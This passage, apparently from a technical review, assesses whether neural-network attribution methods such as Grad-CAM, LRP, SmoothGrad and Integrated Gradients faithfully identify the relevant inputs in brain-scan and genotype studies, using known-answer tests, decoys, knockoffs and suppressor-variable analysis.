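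Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, made two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test gives maps of pure noise an excellent score, because two such maps have nothing in common. Randomising a layer may also leave the network's behaviour largely intact, because many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. A faithful map should then stay largely the same too. They also ran their own test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP picked out patches that mattered more to the output than those chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

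Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should only be pass or fail, not a way to rank methods. That seems right, because a map that stays the same when every weight is randomised can't reflect what the network learned, but one that changes may still be wrong, as Grad-CAM's maps turned out to be.

### A target that depends on one region

One way to test attribution methods against a known answer is to insert artificial lesions into brain scans and train a network to detect them. Siegel and colleagues cite examples from 2021, 2022 and 2024. The researcher knows exactly where each lesion is, but the network learns to detect artificial marks. An attribution method that locates these marks well could do badly on slight thinning of the cortex.

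Siegel and colleagues changed what the network had to predict and left the scans unaltered. They used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study that supplies measurements with each scan, such as the volume of the left hippocampus. The raw measurements are unsuitable as targets because they correlate with head size, age and the size of other regions. A network could predict hippocampal volume partly from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. If its map then highlighted the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the map was wrong or the network had used them in its prediction.

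They therefore removed the part of each measurement that it shares with the rest of the brain. For the hippocampus, they took a set of 99 measurements of structures below the cortex and dropped all the hippocampal ones. They condensed the others with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a list of summary scores, called components. A regression then predicted the hippocampal volume v_i of person i from that person's components c_ik:

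v_i = b_0 + Σ_k b_k c_ik + e_i

The researchers used the residual e_i as the target. It is high in someone whose left hippocampus is larger than expected from the rest of their brain. They removed between 15 components, for the brain stem, and 425, for the area of the gyrus rectus, a strip of cortex above the eyes. They chose each number by visually checking which voxels still correlated with the target.

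To check that the signal was local, they blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks. For the hippocampus, R², the share of the variation that the network predicts, fell from 0.72 to 0.04. For the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, it fell from 0.74 to 0. For the brain stem, R² was still 0.31 after blanking, so that region makes a poor test case.

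One weakness of this check is that Siegel and colleagues also blanked out a margin around each region. They give its width as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If it was 20 mm, the experiment shows only that the signal is in or near the region.

The other weakness is that e_i depends on the components as well as on the hippocampus. To predict it well, a network has to compare the hippocampus with the rest of the brain, so it may use other regions as context. Blanking out the hippocampus can't reveal this, because the context is useless by itself. Comparison with a network given only the hippocampus would show how much the context adds. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that such regions, called suppressor variables, could legitimately receive scores, but argue that maps for medical use should still put the directly related region first. That preference is reasonable, but some of the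 scores they count as errors could accurately reflect what the network uses.

### Four stages and three scores

The first of four stages used ten single-region targets, each measuring the volume, brightness, thickness or surface area of a brain region. For most targets, the training set had scans from about 36,600 people and the final test set had scans from about 4,600. The network was a 3D ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and skip connections.

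The second stage used two "artificial diseases". In one, a person counted as a patient if the corrected area of the gyrus rectus was above the 60th percentile and the corrected volume of the caudate, a neighbour of the putamen, was at or below the 40th. Siegel and colleagues left out anyone between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measure. A good map should highlight both regions. The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. Calling everyone healthy would have been correct for about 75%, so the networks had learned something but were far from perfect.

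In the third stage, the network predicted the total volume of white matter lesions, small bright spots that become more common with age and vascular disease. These lesions are real and their locations differ from person to person, so the correct answer for each person is a software-drawn outline of their own lesions. The network predicted the total volume very well, with an R² of 0.93.

The fourth stage, predicting age, has no known answer. Siegel and colleagues compared the 17 highest-scoring regions in each map with 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. This is the same kind of check as in the studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, and it deserves less weight than the other three stages.

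Their main score is relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of a map's total score that falls inside the correct region. If A_j is the score of voxel j,

RMA = Σ_(j in region) |A_j| / Σ_(all j) |A_j|

They first smoothed each map and dropped every value below the 99th percentile, so RMA describes only the strongest parts of the map. This would remove most weak scores spread over the whole brain, such as those a network might produce if it used overall brain size as context.

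Two further measures apply to the single-region targets. The true positive rate is the share of people for whom the correct region ranks among the top three in the map. A random ranking would put it there at most about 3% of the time. The false positive rate is the share of people whose map has a high score in the wrong place, meaning more than 2 cm from the correct region and above the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of that region. One such score could be enough for a map to count, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the map is wrong.

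### Results for single regions

The table gives the results for eight targets. The Grad-CAM figures are for the last convolutional layer, the usual choice, and the LRP figures are for one of the four sets of sharing rules that Siegel and colleagues tried.

| Target | R² | Grad-CAM: region found | SmoothGrad: region found | LRP: false positives | SmoothGrad: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
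| Caudate volume | 0.88 | 84% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Pallidum brightness | 0.74 | 71% | 99% | 28% | 1% |
| Putamen brightness | 0.74 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 1% |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.72 | 6% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.51 | 14% | 100% | 83% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.46 | 68% | 99% | 32% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus area | 0.41 | 61% | 99% | 22% | 2% |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.27 | 0% | 99% | 98% | 4% |

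Grad-CAM was right 38% of the time on average, far more often than chance, but it found the caudate in most people and the putamen in none. A researcher with real patients would have no way to know whether it had found the right region.

Taking the Grad-CAM map from an earlier layer, which gives finer detail, improved detection of one region but worsened detection of another. With the third of the network's four groups of layers, Grad-CAM found the hippocampus in 65% of people instead of 6%, but the caudate in 8% instead of 84%. The choice of layer can therefore determine which region a study reports, and Hu and colleagues did not report which layer they used.

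All four versions of LRP had high false positive rates, from 41% to 72% for the hippocampus and from 86% to 99% for the insular gyrus. The false patterns were often widespread and similar in both hemispheres, so a reader could easily mistake them for a real effect involving many regions. LRP did better on the lateral ventricles, which are large and stand out sharply from the surrounding tissue, but it still produced artefacts there.

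SmoothGrad's weakest result was for the thickness of the postcentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that processes touch, where 22% of maps had a false positive. It did well even on the insular gyrus, where the network predicted only about a quarter of the variation. It was the best method at locating lesions, although its maps of individual people were less sharp for lesions than for single regions. Siegel and colleagues repeated the main analyses with another convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and found the same overall pattern.

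### Contradictory maps of multiple sclerosis

Siegel and colleagues also studied a case where the answer is unknown. They trained a network to predict age from scans, then made maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people matched on age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. Multiple sclerosis damages the brain and often enlarges the ventricles, as ageing does.

In maps made with LRP, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles contributed more to the predicted age in patients than in healthy people. A researcher would conclude from these maps that the network mistook the effects of the disease for ageing. SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value, gave the opposite result, and the researcher would conclude that the network had learned to discount those effects. The contradiction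 reappeared when Siegel and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start.

They write that the two accounts can't both be true, which is slightly too strong because the methods measure different things. SmoothGrad estimates how the output would respond to a small change in the input, while LRP divides the output among the inputs. If the network's response to large ventricles had levelled off, SmoothGrad could show low sensitivity to them while LRP showed a large contribution. But DeepLIFT also measures contributions, and its maps agreed with SmoothGrad's, so this difference probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Researchers who used only one of the six methods would have seen no sign of the conflict.

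### The opposite ranking on photographs

To find out why the popular methods did so badly, Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 ordinary photographs, using the outline of the main object as the correct answer. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM scoring high and SmoothGrad doing less well.

Their explanation is that the popular methods suit photographs. Grad-CAM relies on a network's late layers. In a network trained on photographs, these layers have combined edges and shapes into whole objects, and Grad-CAM needs those objects to be fairly large. A white matter lesion is a few unusually bright voxels, with no parts to combine. LRP's standard rules became popular partly because they give clean outlines of objects. In a brain scan, the ventricles and the brain stem have the sharpest outlines, whether or not the network uses them.

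The photographs are a weaker test than the scans. A network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. A faithful map would then include the water, and this test would count that as an error. A method that always outlined the main object, whatever parts of the image the network used, would score very well. The reversal shows that good results on photographs don't carry over to brain scans, but it is less clear that LRP and Grad-CAM are faithful even on photographs.

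In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a faint watermark to some of the photographs. In one version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped to tell them apart. In a second version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third, none did. The first network clearly used the watermark. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

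Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP. When a test photograph had the watermark, the watermarked area scored about twice the average for the image, whichever network they used. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's score. Whether the watermark had been a clue or irrelevant in training explained 2% to 3% of the variation.

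High scores from the network trained without watermarks may be legitimate, because adding watermarks made that network less accurate. The second network's maps are harder to justify, because they highlighted watermarks almost as strongly as the first network's maps did, even though the second network was about equally accurate with and without watermarks.

When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low numbers, the watermark's score mostly fell instead of rising under Integrated Gradients and one form of LRP. Something similar could happen in brain studies that use a baseline of zero, such as the one by Dolci and colleagues. Clark and colleagues didn't test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

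### The case for LRP and Grad-CAM

Siegel and colleagues attribute LRP's failures in the brain tests to rule sets developed on photographs, not to the method as a whole. Input × Gradient, which they treat as the most basic form of LRP, performed well. They suspect three causes for the failures. The rules favour sharp boundaries, such as those between brain tissue and fluid. Some rules also give less weight to inputs that lower the output, which matters little for finding an object but can distort the map when the model predicts a continuous measurement. Finally, very bright or dark voxels may receive inflated scores. Siegel and colleagues have not yet separated these causes, so it is not known which new rules would fix the problem.

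This reply defends LRP as a framework, but it doesn't defend published maps made with the standard rules. If a study reports only that it used "LRP", readers can't tell whether the problem applies.

The scoring may have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage because its maps are coarse. A blurred patch over the middle of the brain covers several small structures, and which of them ranks in the top three may be largely luck, so some of the misses on the putamen could be near misses. Grad-CAM also discards evidence that lowers the output, which suits a diagnosis better than a measurement that is below average in about half of people. But that doesn't explain its poor scores on the artificial diseases, which are diagnoses. At best, these points support using Grad-CAM to point to a broad area, not to name a region or a connection.

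### From structural scans to connectivity

All the brain evidence comes from structural scans and two convolutional networks. Siegel and colleagues list functional MRI and transformers, the networks behind large language models, among the cases still to test. A University of Tübingen project, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, will run from 2026 to 2028 and extend the same kind of test to more types of network.

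The signals were also much easier to learn than those in most fusion studies. SmoothGrad worked even for a target that the network predicted weakly, but that network had trained on more than 36,000 people, while many fusion studies have a few hundred. A network that has partly memorised a small sample may have much noisier gradients, and SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of a scan won't remove errors in what the network learned.

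LRP might produce fewer false positives on connectivity matrices than on scans, because matrices have no ventricles or tissue boundaries for it to highlight wrongly. Grad-CAM should do no better on matrices than on scans, because its maps of a matrix depend on the order in which the atlas lists brain regions.

Researchers could adapt the method of Siegel and colleagues to find out. They could choose one connection, remove the part of its strength that the other connections predict, and train a network to predict the remainder. The removed part is a weighted sum of the other connections, so the remainder is a weighted sum of entries in the matrix, with weights that researchers could calculate beforehand. They would then know how much the network should rely on the chosen connection and how much on the others as context, which the tests on scans could not establish. Running the test with 300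 people as well as 30,000 would show how far to trust a map from a typical fusion study.

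## Tests on genotypes with a known answer

Known-answer tests are easier to build for genotypes than for brain scans, because a researcher can add an invented variant to the data as one more column of 0s, 1s and 2s. Reynolds and Pan added such variants to data from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants and trained networks to predict height from more than half a million variants. They measured how many invented variants each attribution method found, how much noise it included, and how much the scores changed when they retrained the network. The maps found every variant with a simple effect but missed most of those with complicated effects, and the longer lists were mostly noise. Tests on smaller samples suggest that maps from a typical fusion study would do much worse.

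### Planted variants, decoys and retrained networks

Reynolds and Pan used only unrelated white British participants, which limits differences in ancestry, and adjusted height for age and sex. Their networks had three hidden layers, with each unit receiving input from the whole layer below, so the order of the variants made no difference. They trained one network with the invented variants, one to measure noise, and ten to measure stability.

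They planted 400 variants of four kinds. Each copy of an additive variant changes height by the same amount. A dominant variant has its full effect with one copy, and a recessive variant has an effect only with two. The last hundred formed 50 interacting pairs, in which neither variant alone predicts height well but the combination does.

The researchers constructed these variants backwards, starting from each person's height. If y is standardised height and e is random noise, they computed

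z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) e

and converted z into a count of 0, 1 or 2, using cut-offs that gave the variant a realistic frequency. The correlation ρ was between 0.018 and 0.070, so each variant accounted for at most half a per cent of the variation in height. For a pair A and B with counts g and allele frequencies p, they made the product (g_A − 2p_A)(g_B − 2p_B) correlate with height, while keeping each variant's own correlation below 0.01. Recall is the share of planted variants that an attribution method ranks among its top K.

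To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan gave another network a decoy for every real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling genotypes among people, so a decoy is as common as the real variant but can't help to predict height. The number of decoys in the top K then estimates how many useless real variants are there too:

precision = 1 − (decoys in the top K) / (real variants in the top K)

A network that had learned nothing would rank as many decoys as real variants, and precision would be about zero.

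For stability, they divided the standard deviation of a variant's score across the ten networks by its average score.

### What the maps found

Every method ranked all the additive variants in its top 1%, and so did a GWAS on the same people. This was an easy test because, with about 265,000 people in the training set, a correlation of 0.018 is about nine standard errors from zero, well past the usual GWAS threshold. The other results varied more. DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP were within about 0.01 of Integrated Gradients on every measure, so the table omits them.

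| Method | Dominant, top 1% | Recessive, top 1% | Interacting, top 1% | Precision, top 1% | Precision, top 10% | Precision, top 20% | Relative deviation (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Plain gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
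| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GWAS | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – | – |

Recessive variants were hard to find because at most 4% of people had two copies. Integrated Gradients without smoothing did no better than chance, which would put 1% of them in the top 1% of the ranking. The GWAS recall of 0.00 is weaker evidence against GWAS than it seems, because recall depends on rank and thousands of real variants that affect height could rank above the planted ones. In the top 10%, GWAS found 44% of the recessive variants, the same share as Integrated Gradients.

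The result for interacting variants is the best evidence that networks can find something GWAS can't. GWAS ranked only 2% of these variants in its top 10%, so their separate effects were too weak to explain why the networks ranked about 20% of them in the top 1%. But GWAS is a weak baseline here because it tests one variant at a time, and geneticists also have tests designed for pairs. In a simulation described in *Turning heterogeneity of statistical epistasis networks to an advantage*, three such tests each found two of the four interacting pairs in the data.

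A map with one score per variant also can't show which variants interact. Van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, tested methods that score pairs of variants. One method changes a single variant, recomputes the DeepLIFT map and checks which other variants' scores change. They used the methods to pick candidate pairs from networks trained on data from 66,280 people with and without inflammatory bowel disease. They then ran an ordinary association test on the candidates, and seven pairs were significant. This seems sensible, because the network is only used to shorten the list and its scores don't have to be treated as proof.

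### What a cut-off implies

The network with decoys had about 1.17 million inputs, half of them real. The plain gradient's top 10% contained 117,026 inputs at a precision of 0.505, which works out to about 78,300 real variants and 38,700 decoys. Because there were as many decoys as real inputs, about 38,700 of the selected real variants should also be noise. A laboratory that picked ten of the selected real variants at random for further study would expect about five to be useless, and could not use the map to tell which ones.

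The precision of a whole list also hides how poor its lower end is. Here are the counts for the plain gradient, calculated from the published precision figures:

| Part of the ranking | Real variants | Expected to be informative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,800 | 9,900 | 92% |
| Next 9% | 67,500 | 29,600 | 44% |
| Next 10% | 64,000 | 11,000 | 17% |

Extending the list from the top 10% to the top 20% adds about five useless variants for every useful one. Dolci and colleagues kept the top 35% of their variants, a looser cut-off than any in this test, but their variants came from a GWAS and were more likely to be informative to begin with.

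These percentages are specific to height and to this sample. Very many variants affect height, so a long list can still contain many real ones. For a trait affected by fewer variants, or a network that had learned less, the same cut-off would let through more false positives. Researchers can estimate the precision in their own study by adding decoys and retraining the network, which takes little compute with a few hundred variants.

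Another option is to set the cut-off from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, trained ten such networks to see how high scores go when there is nothing to learn, and calculated approximate p-values from the result. Unlike a percentile cut-off, one based on these p-values can select no variants.

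### How much the scores moved

With a median relative deviation of 0.38 to 0.46, a typical variant with an average score of 10 has a standard deviation of about 4 across networks. The ten networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the participants during training. Scores from a single network therefore depend a good deal on chance. Averaging the scores over ten networks would cut the standard deviation to about 1.3.

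Reynolds and Pan took the median over all variants, most of which probably have little effect on height, so the top variants may be more stable across networks than the median variant. They did not report how many variants stayed in the top 1% from one network to the next, a figure that would be more useful to someone reading a gene list.

### Why the plain gradient came first

Reynolds and Pan combined recall, precision and stability into one score, and the plain gradient scored highest, at 0.66. The other three methods scored about 0.64 with SmoothGrad and 0.53 without it. The plain gradient's lead over the smoothed methods is small, and the recall and precision figures each come from a single network, so another training run might reverse the ranking.

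The large gap between the plain gradient and the other three unsmoothed methods probably comes from the baseline, the most common genotype. The plain gradient uses no baseline, but under the other three, anyone with the baseline genotype scores zero, and between 86% and 90% of people had no copies of a planted dominant variant. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, so the noisy input almost never matches the baseline exactly, and recall of dominant variants rose from 0.39 to 0.99 when it was used.

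If this explanation is right, the ranking should change with the baseline, and in two other tests it did. In *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*, Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026) compared the same four methods on 15 networks that assign people to one of 24 populations. They shuffled the genotypes of each person's highest-scoring variants first and measured how quickly accuracy fell, using the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means a faster fall. The area was 0.036 for Integrated Gradients, 0.201 for the plain gradient and 0.481 when they shuffled variants at random. Their baseline was the average genotype, from which nearly everyone differs at least slightly.

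Another difference is that Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues wanted to know which variants supported one person's prediction, whereas Reynolds and Pan wanted to know which variants mattered across everyone. A plain gradient is poorly suited to explaining one person's prediction. If a person has no copies of a variant and the gradient is positive, adding copies would raise the output, so having none may count against the prediction.

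They also tried other baselines. Averaging over randomly chosen real people worked about as well as the average genotype (0.040 against 0.039 with DeepLIFT), while random genotypes drawn without regard to their frequency did worst, at 0.055. This supports using realistic genotypes as baselines, though the baseline mattered much less here than the choice between the plain gradient and the other methods.

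Yelmen and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients produced fewer false positives than the plain gradient. They coded genotypes as −1, 0 and 1, so their all-zero baseline represented a person with one copy of each letter at every variant. Unlike a baseline of zero copies, this baseline stays the same whichever letter the laboratory counts.

### From 265,000 people to a few hundred

Reynolds and Pan had far more data than any fusion study. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained their gCAM-CCL network on data from about 240 people. In a sample that small, even the strongest planted variant's correlation of 0.070 would be about one standard error from zero, so perfect recall of additive variants can't be expected at that size. Reynolds and Pan also used no scans or convolutional layers, and they did not test Grad-CAM, LRP or attention weights, which several fusion studies relied on.

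Yelmen and colleagues used a sample between these extremes, with real genotypes from 9,139 Estonians at 290,522 positions. They simulated traits that depended on 100 or 1,000 of those positions. Integrated Gradients had fewer false positives than logistic regression in most settings but also found fewer of the true variants. Unlike in the height study, it had no clear advantage for interacting variants. The simulation's design may explain this. When two variants affect a trait through the product of their counts, each usually also has some effect by itself, which logistic regression can detect. Reynolds and Pan had deliberately removed such effects.

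The test closest to a fusion study is by Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*. Their network predicts Parkinson's disease from MRI scans and 1,654 variants in 217 people. To test whether its maps could be trusted, they simulated genotypes by recombining real human chromosomes, which keeps the correlations between neighbouring variants. They made a trait depend on 30 of the variants, then trained on 200, 500 or 2,000 simulated people.

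The trait depended on dominant effects and interactions. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision at the ranks where the causal variants appear. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.018. The more lenient score also gives credit for close neighbours of a causal variant.

| Method | 200 people | 500 people | 2,000 people | 200 people, lenient |
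|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| SHAP with real genotypes as background | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Niwarthana and colleagues' method | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

With 200 people, all the methods beat chance, but none produced a list reliable enough for choosing genes. Niwarthana and colleagues had decided in advance that if this happened, they would not treat the rankings from their real data as reliable, and they kept to that decision. Additive effects were easier. Integrated Gradients scored about 0.44 with 500 people and 0.61 with 2,000, but they report no additive result for 200. Real diseases are likely to be harder than this simulation, because their genetic risk is usually spread over far more than 30 variants.

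Integrated Gradients scores were also unstable. When the Parkinson's network was retrained from different random starts, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.52 between runs, compared with 0.83 for the paper's own method. That method replaces the straight line from baseline to patient with a path through the genotypes of other real people, so less of the calculation relies on combinations of variants that nobody has.

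It isn't clear that the route caused the improvement. Every stop on the route has to match both ends at each variant where the ends match each other. In the Parkinson's data, a patient and a baseline person matched at about 1,040 of the 1,654 variants on average, and an unrelated third person would almost never match both of them at all 1,040. When no such person exists, the method falls back to a straight line. Niwarthana and colleagues report an average of 4.1 steps per route, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

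Two other simulation studies also found problems with small samples and with using maps to choose variants. Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025) found that deep networks outperformed linear models only when the number of samples was at least 20% of the number of possible interactions. The 565 variants used by Dolci and colleagues have 159,330 possible pairwise interactions, so by that threshold they would have needed about 32,000 people, but they had genotypes for only 405. In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues simulated 350,000 variants in 1,000 or 5,000 people, and also ran tests on gene activity and real data. They concluded that attribution methods are more useful for checking a model than for choosing variants, and that methods that select inputs during training did better.

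### Neighbours and knockoffs

Even with more participants, the decoys in the height study could not separate causal variants from their correlated neighbours. Shuffling a variant removes its correlation with its real neighbours as well as its link to height. Suppose a network predicts Alzheimer's disease, and a harmless variant in TOMM40 scores high because people often inherit it with the E4 form of APOE. Its decoy has no correlation with E4 and scores low, so the test counts the TOMM40 variant as informative. The planted variants don't reveal the problem either, because Reynolds and Pan generated each one separately, with no correlated neighbours. Their precision figures therefore measure how well a map separates associated variants from unassociated ones, and they count a causal variant's neighbours as successes.

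Reynolds and Pan suggest knockoff variables as a remedy. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variant that keeps its correlations with all the other variants. The copy for TOMM40 correlates with E4 about as strongly as the real TOMM40 variant does. Researchers generate it without using the diagnosis, so it contains no information about the disease beyond what the real variants already provide. They then train the network on real variants and knockoffs together and compute, for each variant j,

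W_j = score of the real variant − score of its knockoff

If the TOMM40 variant matters only because of E4, its knockoff is an equally good stand-in, and W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. E4 itself should clearly beat its knockoff. The negative values therefore show how many positive values are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, researchers choose the smallest threshold t for which

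(1 + number of variants with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of variants with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

With 100 variants above t and 9 below −t, the ratio is 10/100, which meets a 10% limit.

*SelectPFN* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. It does require that the distribution of the inputs is known and that the score treats a variant and its knockoff in the same way. A poor attribution method would find fewer variants but would not fill the list with false ones. This makes knockoffs attractive for neural networks, whose maps are hard to validate directly. Ge and Lu (2025) combined knockoffs with gradient scores in *DiffKnock*, but they applied the method to gene activity in mouse cells, not to genotypes.

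*BIGKnock* reports an analysis of nine UK Biobank traits in which a conventional test found 2,295 associations between genes and traits. Only 1,349 of them (58.8%) also passed a knockoff test, even though its threshold was more lenient. The knockoff test removed some of the others because they were due to linkage disequilibrium.

When two variants are almost always inherited together, neither can score clearly higher than its knockoff, so the usual solution is to test them as a group. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to genome-wide association studies* does this for 630,017 variants. The knockoff method also can't identify a causal variant that the laboratory chip didn't measure, but it can still select that variant's measured neighbours.

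Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to using knockoffs in ordinary association tests, since *It's a wrap* reports analyses that took less than 15 minutes per trait on one processor. A neural network needs more computation because knockoffs double its inputs and require a new round of training. Yelmen and colleagues decided against knockoffs partly for this reason, but they had 290,522 variants. Most fusion studies have only a few hundred or a few thousand, so the added computation would be small.

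*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) describes a related method that approximately controls the false discovery rate for many kinds of deep network, provided that the first layer is fully connected. The method doesn't cover gCAM-CCL, because both of its branches begin with convolutions. With knockoffs, a list needs at least ten variants to satisfy the formula above at a 10% limit, so a study with a few hundred people would often end up with none.

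## Why a map can be true to the model and wrong about biology

Known-answer tests check whether a map finds the inputs a network relies on. Even a map that passed all of them would not show why the network relies on those inputs. A connection can score high because it helps the network cancel out head movement, and a variant can score high because it is more common in people of a certain ancestry. Both scores could accurately reflect what the network uses, but a researcher would still be wrong to treat them as clues to a disease.

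### Inputs that cancel noise

Suppose connection A reflects a trait, such as reading ability, but also how much the person moved in the scanner. Connection B reflects only the movement, which has nothing to do with reading. With s for the trait signal and m for movement:

A = s + m

B = m

A network that used A alone would make errors whenever someone moved a lot. The best predictor is A − B, which equals s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so B counts as much as A, even though B is a suppressor variable that would not help predict the trait by itself.

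Attribution methods reproduce these weights. The gradient is (1, −1). For a person with s = 0.2 and m = 0.3, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives attributions of 0.5 to A and −0.3 to B, which correctly add up to the model's output of 0.2.

A suppressor can even rank highest. Suppose ten connections each contain the signal, the movement and some independent noise. The best linear predictor averages the ten and subtracts B, giving B ten times the weight of each connection. If signal, movement and noise have equal variance, B still scores almost six times as high as each of the ten after multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation.

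*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described this problem for linear models of brain data. In one example, a classifier separates two experimental conditions using two measurement channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. Using both raises the correlation to 0.92, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This is partly because the second channel varies much less. After adjusting for that, its weight is about 43% of the first channel's, which is still a lot for a channel with no information about the condition.

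### From weights to activation patterns

Their remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern. The weights are a recipe for extracting the signal from the data, whereas the pattern describes where in the data the signal appears. For a linear model with weights W, the pattern is

P = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σ_x holds the covariances among the inputs and Σ_ŝ those among the model's outputs. With a single output ŝ, this reduces to

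p_j = Cov(x_j, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the movement example, the output is s. A's value is 1, and B's is 0 because B does not vary with s. The pattern (1, 0) correctly shows that only A carries the trait signal.

This works for linear models, but it often adds little to a simpler analysis. For ordinary least-squares regression, Haufe and colleagues note, the covariance between each input and the trait gives the same pattern without a model. The pattern also depends on having a good model, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial, advises caution when a model predicts poorly. The genetic branches of several fusion networks do predict poorly. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) objects that multiplying by the covariance blurs the important information over all sensors and time points.

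Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extended the argument from weights to attribution methods. They derived formulas for a problem with one informative input and one suppressor, whose noise has a correlation of c. The best classifier's weights have the ratio

w_2 / w_1 = −c s_1 / s_2

where s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the suppressor gets a score whenever c is not zero. The activation pattern gives it exactly zero.

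Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME among the methods that give scores to suppressors, although the result for Shapley values may depend on the version used. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly on simulated data containing suppressors.

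The original conversion does not cover neural networks, which are not linear. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

A person belongs to one class if s1 and s2 have the same sign, and to the other if they don't. The best classifier therefore computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1 × s2. The gradient of this product with respect to x3 is s1 − s2, so x3, the suppressor, gets a nonzero score in almost everyone.

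PatternLocal fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one person's data. It then measures how each input varies with that model's output among similar people in the training data. On artificial images it mostly outperformed other attribution methods, although simple edge detectors did as well or better in one test with correlated noise.

PatternLocal would be hard to use in a fusion study, because among a few hundred people with thousands of connections measured in each, hardly anyone closely resembles anyone else. Its scores also depend on who counts as similar. The proof that the suppressor, x3, scores zero uses the correlations in the whole population. Among people who are very similar to each other, those correlations shrink, and x3's score is no longer zero.

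### Whether a suppressor's score is an error

B's score is correct about the model, because changing B in the input changes the output. Giving each person someone else's value of B raises the mean squared error from zero to twice the variance of the movement. Wilming and colleagues show that suppressors also score as important on the usual tests of faithfulness, which remove or shuffle inputs and measure the loss of accuracy. A map that highlights B would therefore pass these tests.

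*Explainable AI needs formalization* answers that "using a feature" is ambiguous. If someone moved more during the scan, A and B would rise together and the output A − B would stay the same. A change in B affects the output only if A doesn't change with it, and in this example movement always changes both. In that sense, the network uses B to keep its predictions from depending on movement.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. B's score is correct as evidence for claim 1, that the output depends on the input. It is also useful for debugging, because the network would fail at a hospital where movement affected A and B differently. Claim 2, that the input carries information about the trait, is true of B only in a weak sense. B adds information about the trait once A is known, but it does not differ between good and poor readers, so it should not be on a list of connections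 involved in reading.

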